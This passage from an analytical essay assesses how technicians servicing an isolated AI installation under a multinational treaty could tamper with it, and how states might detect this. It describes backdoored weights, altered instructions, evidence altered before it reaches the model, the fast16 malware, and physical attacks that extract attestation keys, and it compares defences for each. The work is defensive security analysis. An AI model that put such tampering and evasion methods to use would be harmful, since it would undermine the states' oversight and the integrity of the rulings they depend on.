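*AIReSim* cites earlier work in which a small proportion of servers accounted for most systematic failures. In Meta's job, all 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent data corruption traced back to seven servers. Investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that machines which had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair, and that the model's developers excluded them from large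 training runs. The treaty site could also exclude such machines and have fewer emergencies, but it would use up its servers faster.

Better fault warnings could also let the treaty site save up repairs for one planned visit, though each technician would then handle more machines. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) reports that ByteDance has deployed a system that predicts one type of GPU memory fault, and that 80 per cent of its alerts proved correct under a two-day confirmation test.

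### How suppliers service isolated systems today

Customers can't install Google's air-gapped cloud on their own hardware. Google surveys the site and sends a plan to an outside manufacturer, which ships finished racks. The smallest standard configuration has 22 servers in three racks, plus a fourth rack for running the system. It uses HPE racks, Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs, according to Google's datasheet. A buyer who signs one contract therefore depends on at least four companies and their suppliers.

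As at an isolated plant, someone carries updates into the installation on an external hard drive or thumb drive, and the customer verifies them with a checksum once they are inside.

Either Google or a "trusted partner" runs the system. Google names Proximus, a telecoms company, as its partner for Belgium and Luxembourg. Google or its delegates also install a smaller portable version, but they leave its updates and monitoring to the customer, so a customer can do much of the routine work.

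Repairs are harder to keep in-house. Under Google's support terms, the customer must first make reasonable efforts to fix a fault. If that fails and Google needs access, the customer must arrange it for Google and anyone Google designates, including for emergency hardware repairs. The customer controls access to its own data but has agreed in advance to admit people it can't yet name. It could presumably negotiate stricter terms if it accepted slower repairs.

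Microsoft offers a similar product, a version of its Azure cloud that runs on a customer's premises without a connection. Microsoft's *Acquire disconnected operations for Azure Local* says that air-gapped customers always have to bring updates in and send logs out for the support staff. Customers need Microsoft's approval to download the installation files, which exceed 250 gigabytes.

Microsoft issues an update package every month, or 360 packages in thirty years. Drivers and firmware come separately from the hardware maker, according to Microsoft's *Solution Builder Extension updates for your Azure Local*, so customers have to trust that company as well as Microsoft.

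The treaty site could refuse most of these updates, because it needs no new features and has no outside network connection through which an attacker could exploit old flaws. But it couldn't refuse all of them for thirty years. A replacement GPU bought in year twelve may need a driver that didn't exist in year one, and that driver may need a newer operating system, so one repair can bring in a lot of new software.

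### The chance of at least one compromised visit

Let *p* be the chance that a visit leaves behind a harmful change that gets past every check, and *N* the number of visits. The chance that a single visit is clean is 1 − *p*. If the visits are independent, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one compromise is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and there are 10,000 visits, this comes to about 63 per cent. The table gives the result for three visiting schedules over thirty years.

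| Chance per visit | Monthly (360 visits) | Weekly (1,560 visits) | Almost daily (10,000 visits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 79% | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.5% | 14% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04% | 0.2% | 1% |

To keep the risk below 1 per cent over 10,000 visits, the site would need to get *p* down to about 1 in a million. If it saved up repairs for a monthly visit, *p* could be as high as about 1 in 36,000, provided that the longer visits were no riskier than the short ones.

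Nobody knows what *p* is for any real site. One crude comparison is TSMC, which had installed tens of thousands of machines by 2018 and reported one serious infection from a new one. That suggests a rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. But this was ordinary malware that was noticed because it stopped factories, so the rate gives little idea of the risk from an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

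The site couldn't prove from experience that it had reached 1 in a million, either. After *n* visits without a compromise, a standard statistical rule would let it conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that *p* is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean visits, *p* could still be as high as 1 in 3,300. Demonstrating 1 in a million would take three million clean visits, or about 8,200 years of daily ones, and the site would have to be sure it hadn't missed a compromise in any of them.

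The formula's bigger weakness is that it wrongly treats the visits as independent. Suppose every technician installs firmware from the same vendor, and the only risk is a 1-in-10,000 chance that someone has corrupted that firmware at the vendor. Each visit still has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being compromised, but either all 10,000 visits are compromised or none is. The chance of at least one compromise therefore falls from 63 per cent to 1 in 10,000.

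If the vendor's firmware is compromised, the compromise affects every server, along with any spares and backup sites that use the same firmware. The calculation about three copies of the weights also no longer holds, because it assumed that the copies would go wrong independently. If one altered piece of firmware can change all three copies in the same way, they will still match, and comparing them won't reveal the change. A vendor with many important customers is also an attractive target, so there's little reason to expect its chance of being compromised to be as low as 1 in 10,000 over thirty years.

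An attacker who chooses when to strike makes the risk worse. If 10,000 visits each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a security failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent. If 9,999 of those visits are perfectly safe and one is certain to fail, the average chance per visit is the same, but the overall chance is 100 per cent. For a given average, uneven security always makes at least one failure more likely, as long as the visits are otherwise independent. An attacker will look for the weak visit, perhaps an emergency repair on a public holiday, and can wait years for it. If the attack fails, he can try again with what he has learned. Stuxnet's attackers infected Behpajooh with three successive versions.

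The formula shows that a risk which looks negligible on any one day can become large over decades, but the 63 per cent figure isn't a forecast. A site worried about a determined attacker should put more effort into its riskiest visits and its shared suppliers than into lowering the average risk.

### Ways to do without outsiders

The treaty site could buy all its spare parts at the start, which would mean fewer deliveries and more time to test the parts. Iran did something similar, keeping thousands of spare centrifuges because the machines were fragile. But if even a third of 7,000 to 20,000 faults required a new part, the site would need 2,300 to 6,700 major parts for 1,000 servers. Some would deteriorate in storage. The parts would also share any flaw unknown at the time of purchase, as with Meta's drives, and an attacker who tampered with that one delivery would have compromised parts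 in the building for decades.

Buying parts as needed is also a problem, because manufacturers stop making old products. Sandia National Laboratories, which helps to maintain the US nuclear arsenal, relied on mainstream chipmakers for more than a decade. Those firms now design increasingly for AI, and Sandia's managers are unsure where they will find chips for high-precision physics, according to Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers*. They are testing chips from a start-up, NextSilicon, that work in a completely different way. Chipmakers favor AI customers today, but a site still running a 2026 model in 2050 may also struggle to find the chips it needs.

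Extra servers are another option. Salpekar and colleagues keep a few GPUs on standby to take over from failed ones. They also divide a training job into groups, so a fault stops only one group. In their tests with 98,000 GPUs, this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 per cent. The treaty site could likewise shut down broken servers and repair them later.

Redundancy couldn't postpone technicians' visits for very long. If 2 per cent of servers failed each month and nobody repaired any, about 30 per cent would still be working after five years. If 5 per cent failed each month, fewer than 5 per cent would still be working. To have 1,000 working servers by then, the site would need to start with about 3,400 at the lower failure rate and 22,000 at the higher one. These figures are too pessimistic because they assume that every failure is permanent and that all servers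 are equally likely to fail, but redundancy clearly makes visits less frequent rather than unnecessary. It also doesn't help against a flaw that all the servers share.

The site could also hire its own technicians, who could swap drives and cables and would know the building better than a visitor. But only the manufacturers can change their own firmware, and they generally keep their most detailed diagnostic tools and designs to themselves. Even Los Alamos, which has decades of experience with supercomputers, worked with HPE and Nvidia to design and install Venado, according to the laboratory's *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos* (2024). Permanent staff would also spend far more time inside than a visitor. A team of twenty whose members stay for ten years on average would need sixty people over thirty years, and a foreign intelligence service would have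 to recruit only one.

Robots may eventually do much of the physical work. A robot at Microsoft has removed and replaced all the connectors on a switch for Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, a delicate job among tangled cables. DatacenterDynamics reported in May 2025 that Microsoft's researchers were working between the second and third of four levels of automation, where robots still need some human supervision. Microsoft says a data centre that fully maintains itself is "many years away".

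Meta is testing robots that swap network cables, restart servers and reseat parts, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). Citing a *WIRED* article, tbreak reports that the robots are slower than technicians, struggle with cables on the floor and need people to open doors for them. One worker thought that a good cable-swapping robot could replace up to 80 per cent of some workloads. That is one person's guess about part of the work, but robots could improve a lot in thirty years, so we shouldn't assume that the treaty site will always need human technicians.

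The installation would still need somebody to service its robots. Meta's robots come from three outside companies, Watney Robotics, Kinova and ABB, and each has its own motors, cameras and software that can fail or need updating. A robot that can reach every server would also be very useful to an attacker, and it wouldn't question an instruction to unplug something, as a technician might.

If AI systems could run the robots and design replacement parts, as Finnveden and colleagues' scenario seems to require, the only person who still visited regularly might be the driver delivering chips. To end those deliveries, the site would need its own chip factory, and even TSMC's factories depend on their equipment suppliers.

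## What a technician could change in an AI installation, and what would reveal it

A technician at the treaty site could shut down the AI installation, leave a lasting way in, change how the model rules or feed it false evidence, depending on what her work order lets her touch. If her firm's software is already infected, she might do any of these without knowing it. Everyone would notice a shutdown within minutes, but a ruling from an altered model could look just like one from an unaltered model, so the states would have to check deliberately for changes to the model.

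### The equipment within reach

A technician could overheat the servers or cut off their electricity by changing the settings of the cooling and power controllers. That might destroy parts, but it couldn't change a ruling. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), treats attacks on power and cooling as a way to stop the service and leaves the defences to separate work. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the American think tank FAI, adds that this equipment matters more when the attacker is a state.

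A state that expected to lose the next ruling might settle for a shutdown. An outage would also bring in technicians at short notice, when guards are most tempted to skip the scan. But servers measure their own temperature, so an attacker who falsified the cooling system's readings would also have to falsify the readings from the servers, and a different company would probably service the servers.

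A technician who works on the servers has more useful targets. Each server has a management processor, a small separate computer on the motherboard that administrators use to switch the server on, monitor it and diagnose faults. Guo and Tomlinson explain that this processor runs independently of the server's operating system, can install firmware and controls how the server starts. They count altered firmware among the most serious threats to an AI data centre, because it can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. Whoever controlled the processor could change the model long after the technician had left. Without a network connection, the attacker couldn't send commands to the altered firmware, so it would need built-in rules for when to act, as Stuxnet had, or would have to wait for the next visit.

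The weights are harder to alter usefully. Random changes would mostly make the model worse. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which deliberately induced memory errors in GPUs substantially reduced a model's accuracy. To make the model favour one state and otherwise behave normally, an attacker would probably have to train an altered version elsewhere and then get somebody to swap the files. The training would require a copy of the weights and a lot of computing power. The altered version could have a backdoor that changes its answers only when a certain cue appears.

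The configuration is easier to change. If the model works from written instructions, a technician could add a sentence telling it to treat a missing inspection report as evidence of compliance. A person reading the instructions could spot that sentence, but nobody can find a backdoor by reading the model's weights.

An attacker could also leave the model alone and change its evidence. The inspectors' reports arrive on discs, and a technician could alter the computer that reads them so that it dropped a paragraph about an undeclared warehouse. An untouched model would then reason correctly from the remaining text and conclude that the state had complied, much like the operators at Natanz who watched replayed readings. Altered logs could hide the missing paragraph from investigators. Guo and Tomlinson recommend detailed records of who used which data and model, but these help only if the technician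 can't edit them.

### Sabotaging a calculation with fast16

The closest known precedent for corrupting a computer's answers without breaking any machinery is fast16. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026), the first public analysis, gives compile dates of July and August 2005 for its two main parts, about two years before the oldest known version of Stuxnet. Symantec's *Fast16* followed with a closer study of what the program changed. Together they describe this sequence:

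1. The program copied itself to other Windows computers on the same local network. It avoided computers with certain security products.
2. It installed a driver that loaded when Windows started and monitored every file read from the disk.
3. When someone opened one of the targeted engineering programs, the driver changed some of the instructions on their way into memory. The file on the disk stayed as it was.
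4. The engineering program then worked normally until it simulated a full-scale explosion in which a material passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium metal normally has a density of about 19.
5. From that point the driver reduced the calculated pressures. One version lowered them gradually towards 1 per cent of their true value, so there was no sudden jump.

SentinelLABS had found possible targets in crash testing, structural analysis and water modelling. Symantec confirmed that two simulation programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, were targets, and concluded from the trigger conditions that the attackers were targeting nuclear weapons research. The conditions are specific enough to make this conclusion convincing. The attackers had also written changes for up to ten versions of the software, which suggests that they followed the target's updates over several years.

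It is unclear whether the sabotage worked. Symantec says a specialist might have noticed inconsistencies, since fast16 altered only certain output values and left related ones alone. The attackers also seem to have added changes for a newer version of the software before those for an older one. Symantec suggests that users may have seen odd results, blamed the update and gone back to the old version, which the attackers then targeted too. Symantec presents this as anecdotal, and it depends on the order in which the attackers wrote their rules. But blaming the update would be a believable mistake, much like replacing centrifuges when the fault is in the controller.

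fast16 also stayed hidden for a very long time. Someone uploaded its main program to VirusTotal nearly a decade before the 2026 analysis, and SentinelLABS found that still only one antivirus product flagged it, with limited confidence. The name had appeared in public in 2017, in a leaked list that told operators at the US National Security Agency what to do if they came across other intruders' software. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". This suggests that somebody at the agency knew of it, but not who made it.

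Fast16 is a limited precedent for the treaty site. Neither analysis explains how it got onto its first computer, so it isn't evidence about technicians. The attackers also knew which formula to change, whereas a language model has no single line of code that decides its rulings on a particular state. But fast16 didn't alter its target's stored files, and an attacker at the treaty site wouldn't have to either. A malicious driver could change the evidence before it reaches the model, or the ruling before it reaches the printer, and do so for only one state.

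### Hashes and attestation

Before the site opens, the states could hash the weights and each keep the result on paper. The weights total 16 trillion bits, or two terabytes, so a computer that reads two gigabytes a second could recompute the hash in about 17 minutes. Nobody knows a practical way to alter a file without changing its hash if the hash function is a modern one.

An attacker would therefore target the computer that does the checking. An infected server could report the right hash whatever was on the disk, much as Stuxnet's false library showed engineers a clean program. Inspectors should read the drive with their own computer. They should also hash the configuration and the surrounding software, since an attacker could change those and leave the weights alone.

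Even a genuine hash covers only the stored file. fast16 would have passed a hash check, because a clean computer reading the same disk would have found the original program. A hash also can't reveal a flaw that was already in the weights when the states approved them.

Attestation is meant to cover part of this gap. When a server starts, a protected part of the processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the list of hashes with a secret key stored in the chip. An inspector checks the signature with the chipmaker's public key and compares the list with the approved one. If the list also covers the weights, the inspector learns what the server loaded, not just what was on the disk.

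But an attacker can still exploit a flaw in an approved program after it has loaded, and if a maker unknowingly signs firmware that contains malware, that firmware will appear on the list as genuine. The inspector also has to trust that nobody has extracted the secret key.

### How physical access broke attestation in 2025

Researchers showed in 2025 that a person who can open a server may be able to get that key. They attacked confidential computing, a set of processor features that encrypt a program's memory so that even the server's owner can't read or change it. Cloud companies sell these features to customers who don't want to trust the cloud company.

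Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory. It cost less than 50 euros and got past Intel's and AMD's protections. KU Leuven said data-centre maintenance staff, for example, could install it, and that the attack would leave no trace. According to Intel, the device could change protected memory as well as read it.

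Battering RAM worked only on servers with an older type of memory. A month later, another group carried out a similar attack on current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the equipment, which cost under $1,000; earlier work had put the price at about $170,000. The group extracted the secret signing key from a fully updated Intel server that passed every official check, and could then sign any attestation report they liked. They also ran AI workloads with no protection while presenting a valid Nvidia attestation from a different computer.

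The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) mentions this condition and says the attack takes three minutes. The condition is an obstacle for a random intruder, but a technician who replaces a memory module and then installs a driver has the necessary hardware and software access as part of the job. At Meta's failure rates, the treaty site would have two or three faults in its servers' main memory each year, so such a visit would be uncommon but not suspicious.

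The chipmakers don't dispute the results. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix, because physical attacks are outside what the feature is meant to prevent. Intel (2025) took the same position. That is reasonable for an ordinary cloud, where guards keep strangers away from the servers. But the attestation then depends on the guards and technicians, so it can't replace trust in them. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't correct the weakness in existing processors with an update, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

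The treaty site could reduce the danger by accepting reports only from a list of processors that the states had inspected together, a measure that Chuang and colleagues describe for other systems. A key stolen from a server elsewhere would then be useless, but one stolen from the site's own servers would still work long after the visit. The site should therefore never take back a server that has been away for repair, and it should seal each case and photograph the seal.

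### Comparing sites and asking known questions

Inspectors can look for tampering by comparing answers from separate sites, without having to trust any chip. If three of the states each run a copy of the model in their own country, inspectors can send the same case to all three. If one site gives a different ruling, something is wrong there. SentinelLABS thought that repeating a calculation on a separate system would have foiled fast16, unless that system was on the same network, where fast16 would probably have infected it too. The three treaty sites should also use different firmware and different maintenance firms, since sharing either could let the same tampering reach all three even with no network between them.

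Using different hardware makes outputs harder to compare. Two makes of GPU add up long lists of numbers in different orders and round them slightly differently, which occasionally changes the word a model chooses. Inspectors would have to compare the rulings instead of requiring identical text, and an attacker could try to hide small changes within the permitted differences. Even a site that began with identical hardware would have this problem after a few rounds of replacements.

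Accidental hardware faults would also cause disagreements. Guo and Tomlinson warn of silent data corruption, in which a chip miscalculates without reporting an error, and say that many defective chips pass the manufacturers' tests. Staff who see a few such cases a year may start to blame every odd ruling on a bad chip, as the staff at Natanz could blame the IR-1 centrifuge. Running the case again on other servers at the same site would help distinguish the two causes, because a defective chip gives wrong answers only where it is installed, whereas altered weights affect every server that loads them.

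Known test questions are simpler to arrange. The states record the model's answers to several thousand invented cases before the site opens, and inspectors ask some of them again each month. If tampering changes a fraction *f* of rulings, the chance of missing it with *k* different questions is (1 − *f*)^*k*. When *f* is 1 in 1,000, that chance is 37 per cent with 1,000 questions and less than 1 per cent with 5,000. But if the change affects only one case in a million, the chance of missing it with 5,000 questions is 99.5 per cent, so a backdoor as selective as fast16 would almost certainly go undetected.

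The test cases also have to stay secret and look like real ones, or an attacker could exempt them from the tampering. Inspectors could rerun old cases as well, to check whether the model still gives the same ruling it gave ten years earlier.

The next table shows which checks would probably reveal which changes. The entries are judgements, and the attestation column assumes that attestation covers the weights and that nobody has stolen the key.

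| Change | Hash, from a clean computer | Attestation | Comparison with another site | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights that change many rulings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New weights with a rare backdoor | Yes | Yes | Only in a case that triggers it | Rarely |
| Program altered in memory, as by fast16 | No | Perhaps | Yes, if the other site is clean | Rarely |
| Corrupted firmware with its maker's signature | No | No | Yes, if it changes a ruling and the other site uses another maker | Rarely |
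| Evidence altered on arrival | No | No | Yes, if the other site gets its own disc | No |
| Flaw in the original weights | No | No | No | Sometimes |

Comparing an installation with one at another site reveals the most and needs no special hardware. But extra sites also mean more technician visits, because three sites need about three times as many repairs as one.

### Staff and suppliers at the highest security levels

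Most work on securing AI models has been about theft. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published the standard framework in 2024. Irregular, one co-author's company, says in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the framework lists 38 ways to attack a model's weights and defines five security levels. Roughly, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a site at level 1 can withstand amateurs and a site at level 3 can withstand criminal groups or insiders. The treaty site would need level 5, which is for a site that a state has made a priority target.

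Even in this framework, isolating a network doesn't rule out an attack. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists access to air-gapped networks and deliberate compromise of the AI supply chain among the attacks it considers.

RAND's later reports are useful mainly for the range of security measures they cover. *Baseline Security Controls* calls for guards, badges, biometric checks and cameras, with entry records kept for 90 days. That would be far too short for the treaty site, where investigators might not suspect a visit until years later. At the other end, in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND expects that protecting research ideas from the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and a supply chain divided so that no supplier sees the whole. RAND considers ideas harder to protect than weights because weights can stay on a few guarded servers.

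Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have drafted detailed requirements for level 5. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their rules for staff and suppliers include the following:

- Five tiers of staff, from baseline checks at the lowest to interviews with the person and their referees at the highest.
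- Top-tier clearance for anyone who enters the protected rooms without an escort, and always with a second person.
- Approval by two people for critical operations on the most sensitive models.
- A list of suppliers ranked by how much damage each could do, with continuing assessments and the same requirements for their subcontractors.
- Inspection of parts for counterfeits and tampering, and background screening of developers.
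- More than one supplier "where feasible".

The last of these is difficult because few companies make the most capable AI chips. Guo and Tomlinson describe the supply of AI hardware as concentrated and poorly secured. Where two suppliers exist, Thiergart and colleagues put encryption devices from both in series on links between buildings, so that one corrupted device doesn't expose the data.

The authors doubt that a private company can vet people well enough and think that governments may have to help. At the treaty site, the states would have to settle which government does the vetting. The other states could distrust a technician with top clearance from one state because that state's intelligence service has interviewed her at length. The states might do better to send her in with an escort from a rival state who understands servers. GCSB's *Product Maintenance and Repairs* (2025), part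 of New Zealand's government security manual, states a preference for cleared technicians who work on the premises and warns that unauthorised repairs can affect the integrity of high-assurance equipment.

Protection against theft doesn't necessarily protect against tampering. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues limits how fast data can leave the most sensitive area, which is a strong defence when a thief needs two terabytes, but a saboteur may need to bring in only one sentence of new instructions. The draft also covers what enters the area, with approved and signed code, a waiting area for incoming data and human review. However, Thiergart and colleagues admit that current methods can't reliably detect data that a skilled attacker has written to mislead a model, and inspectors' reports from a hostile state are data of this kind.

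The draft also helps explain why the 2025 attacks matter for AI chips. To isolate memory and check code, Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs depend on the same kind of protection in the main processor that TEE.fail defeated. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that protect themselves, but such features take years to develop. A site that opened with today's chips would lack those features until it replaced its servers.

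### How far the comparison with Natanz goes

Technicians at the treaty site, like those at Natanz, have a genuine reason to visit and permission to touch the most important equipment. Both sites depend on firms that also work for other customers, and staff at both see the process mainly through computers that an attacker could alter. A site's managers also cannot assume that it is isolated. In 2026, the operators of several AI test environments wrongly believed them to be isolated. In some cases, a partner had misconfigured them.

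The main difference is that people can copy model weights exactly and compare the copies. No two IR-1 centrifuges were identical, and Iran couldn't keep a spare cascade in a vault and check each month that the working one still matched it. Iran also couldn't restore a broken rotor, whereas the treaty site could restore its model from a clean copy within hours. The site's defenders are therefore in a much better position than Iran's engineers were, as long as some copies are beyond the reach of the same technicians and firmware. Restoring the model doesn't undo rulings that the states have already acted on.

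Being able to copy a model also helps the attacker. Stuxnet's developers had to learn the layout of a secret plant and test their code on a costly replica. Someone who stole the weights from the treaty site would have an exact copy of the model, and could adjust a backdoor until it passed every test question they could think of. Servers and GPUs are mass-produced, so an attacker could also buy the same hardware and practise on it. The states should therefore guard against theft even if they care only about tampering.

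Sabotage of the AI installation would also be harder to notice than sabotage at Natanz, where centrifuges broke and the engineers knew that something was wrong long before they knew what. A wrong ruling would cause no physical damage. The losing state would complain, but this would be little evidence of sabotage because it would probably complain about a correct ruling too.

### Lawful changes and unlawful ones

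Anything that lets an attacker corrupt the treaty site would also let its rightful owners correct it or switch it off. The hardware can't distinguish between them, because a signature check shows that someone had the key but not that they were entitled to use it. A general who had just seized power would claim to be the lawful successor.

This is a reason to restrict access as much as possible. The states agreed to the model because none of them could change it after an unfavourable ruling. Any means of changing it could be stolen at some point over thirty years. Any state that lost a ruling could also use a provision for corrections as a pretext, claiming that the model had an error that needed urgent repair. If the states trust the model but fear one another, they may prefer to destroy the keys.

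Destroying them would be safe only if the model were right and stayed right. The tests before opening might have missed a serious flaw, and the table above shows that hashes, attestation and comparison between copies would all preserve it. The treaty might expire, or refer to weapons that no longer exist. People who were children when the site opened would be living under its rulings without having agreed to them. Their governments would have no lawful way to stop it, and might have to use an attacker's methods, such as cutting the power or bribing a technician. The more likely it is that a system could keep its goals indefinitely, the more these risks matter.

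The case for preserving access seems stronger, provided no single state holds it. Cryptographers can divide a key into shares so that a chosen number of shareholders must act together. If five states hold shares and any three are required, no two can change the model alone, and three can still act if the other two refuse or disappear. Suppose that each share has a 10 per cent chance of falling into the wrong hands over thirty years. An attacker would have a 41 per cent chance of getting in if one share were enough, but less than a 1 per cent chance if three were needed. Suppose also that each state has a 20 per cent chance of losing its share. The chance of still having a working key would be 94 per cent if three shares were needed, but only 33 per cent if all five were. These figures assume that the five states fail independently, which three close allies would not.

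Similar controls already protect the signing key at the top of the internet's domain name system. The key's operator does most of the work on it by hand, with strict vetting and two-person rules, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025). Guo and Tomlinson likewise want a person to give final approval before a data centre puts a new model into service.

The five states could require different numbers of votes for different acts. Suspending the site might take two votes, since a mistaken suspension only sends disputes back to diplomats, though two states could abuse that when they expected to lose. Changing the weights might take four. A repair should take no vote, because a proper repair leaves the weights and instructions unchanged, as their hashes would show, so the technician never needs authority to change them.

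New drivers and firmware fall between a repair and a change because they alter the software that runs the model but not the model itself. The states would have to decide whether to vote on them. If they required four votes, as for the weights, any two states could hold up an urgent repair. Without a vote, the vendor that wrote the driver could alter the site's software on its own, which none of the five states could do.
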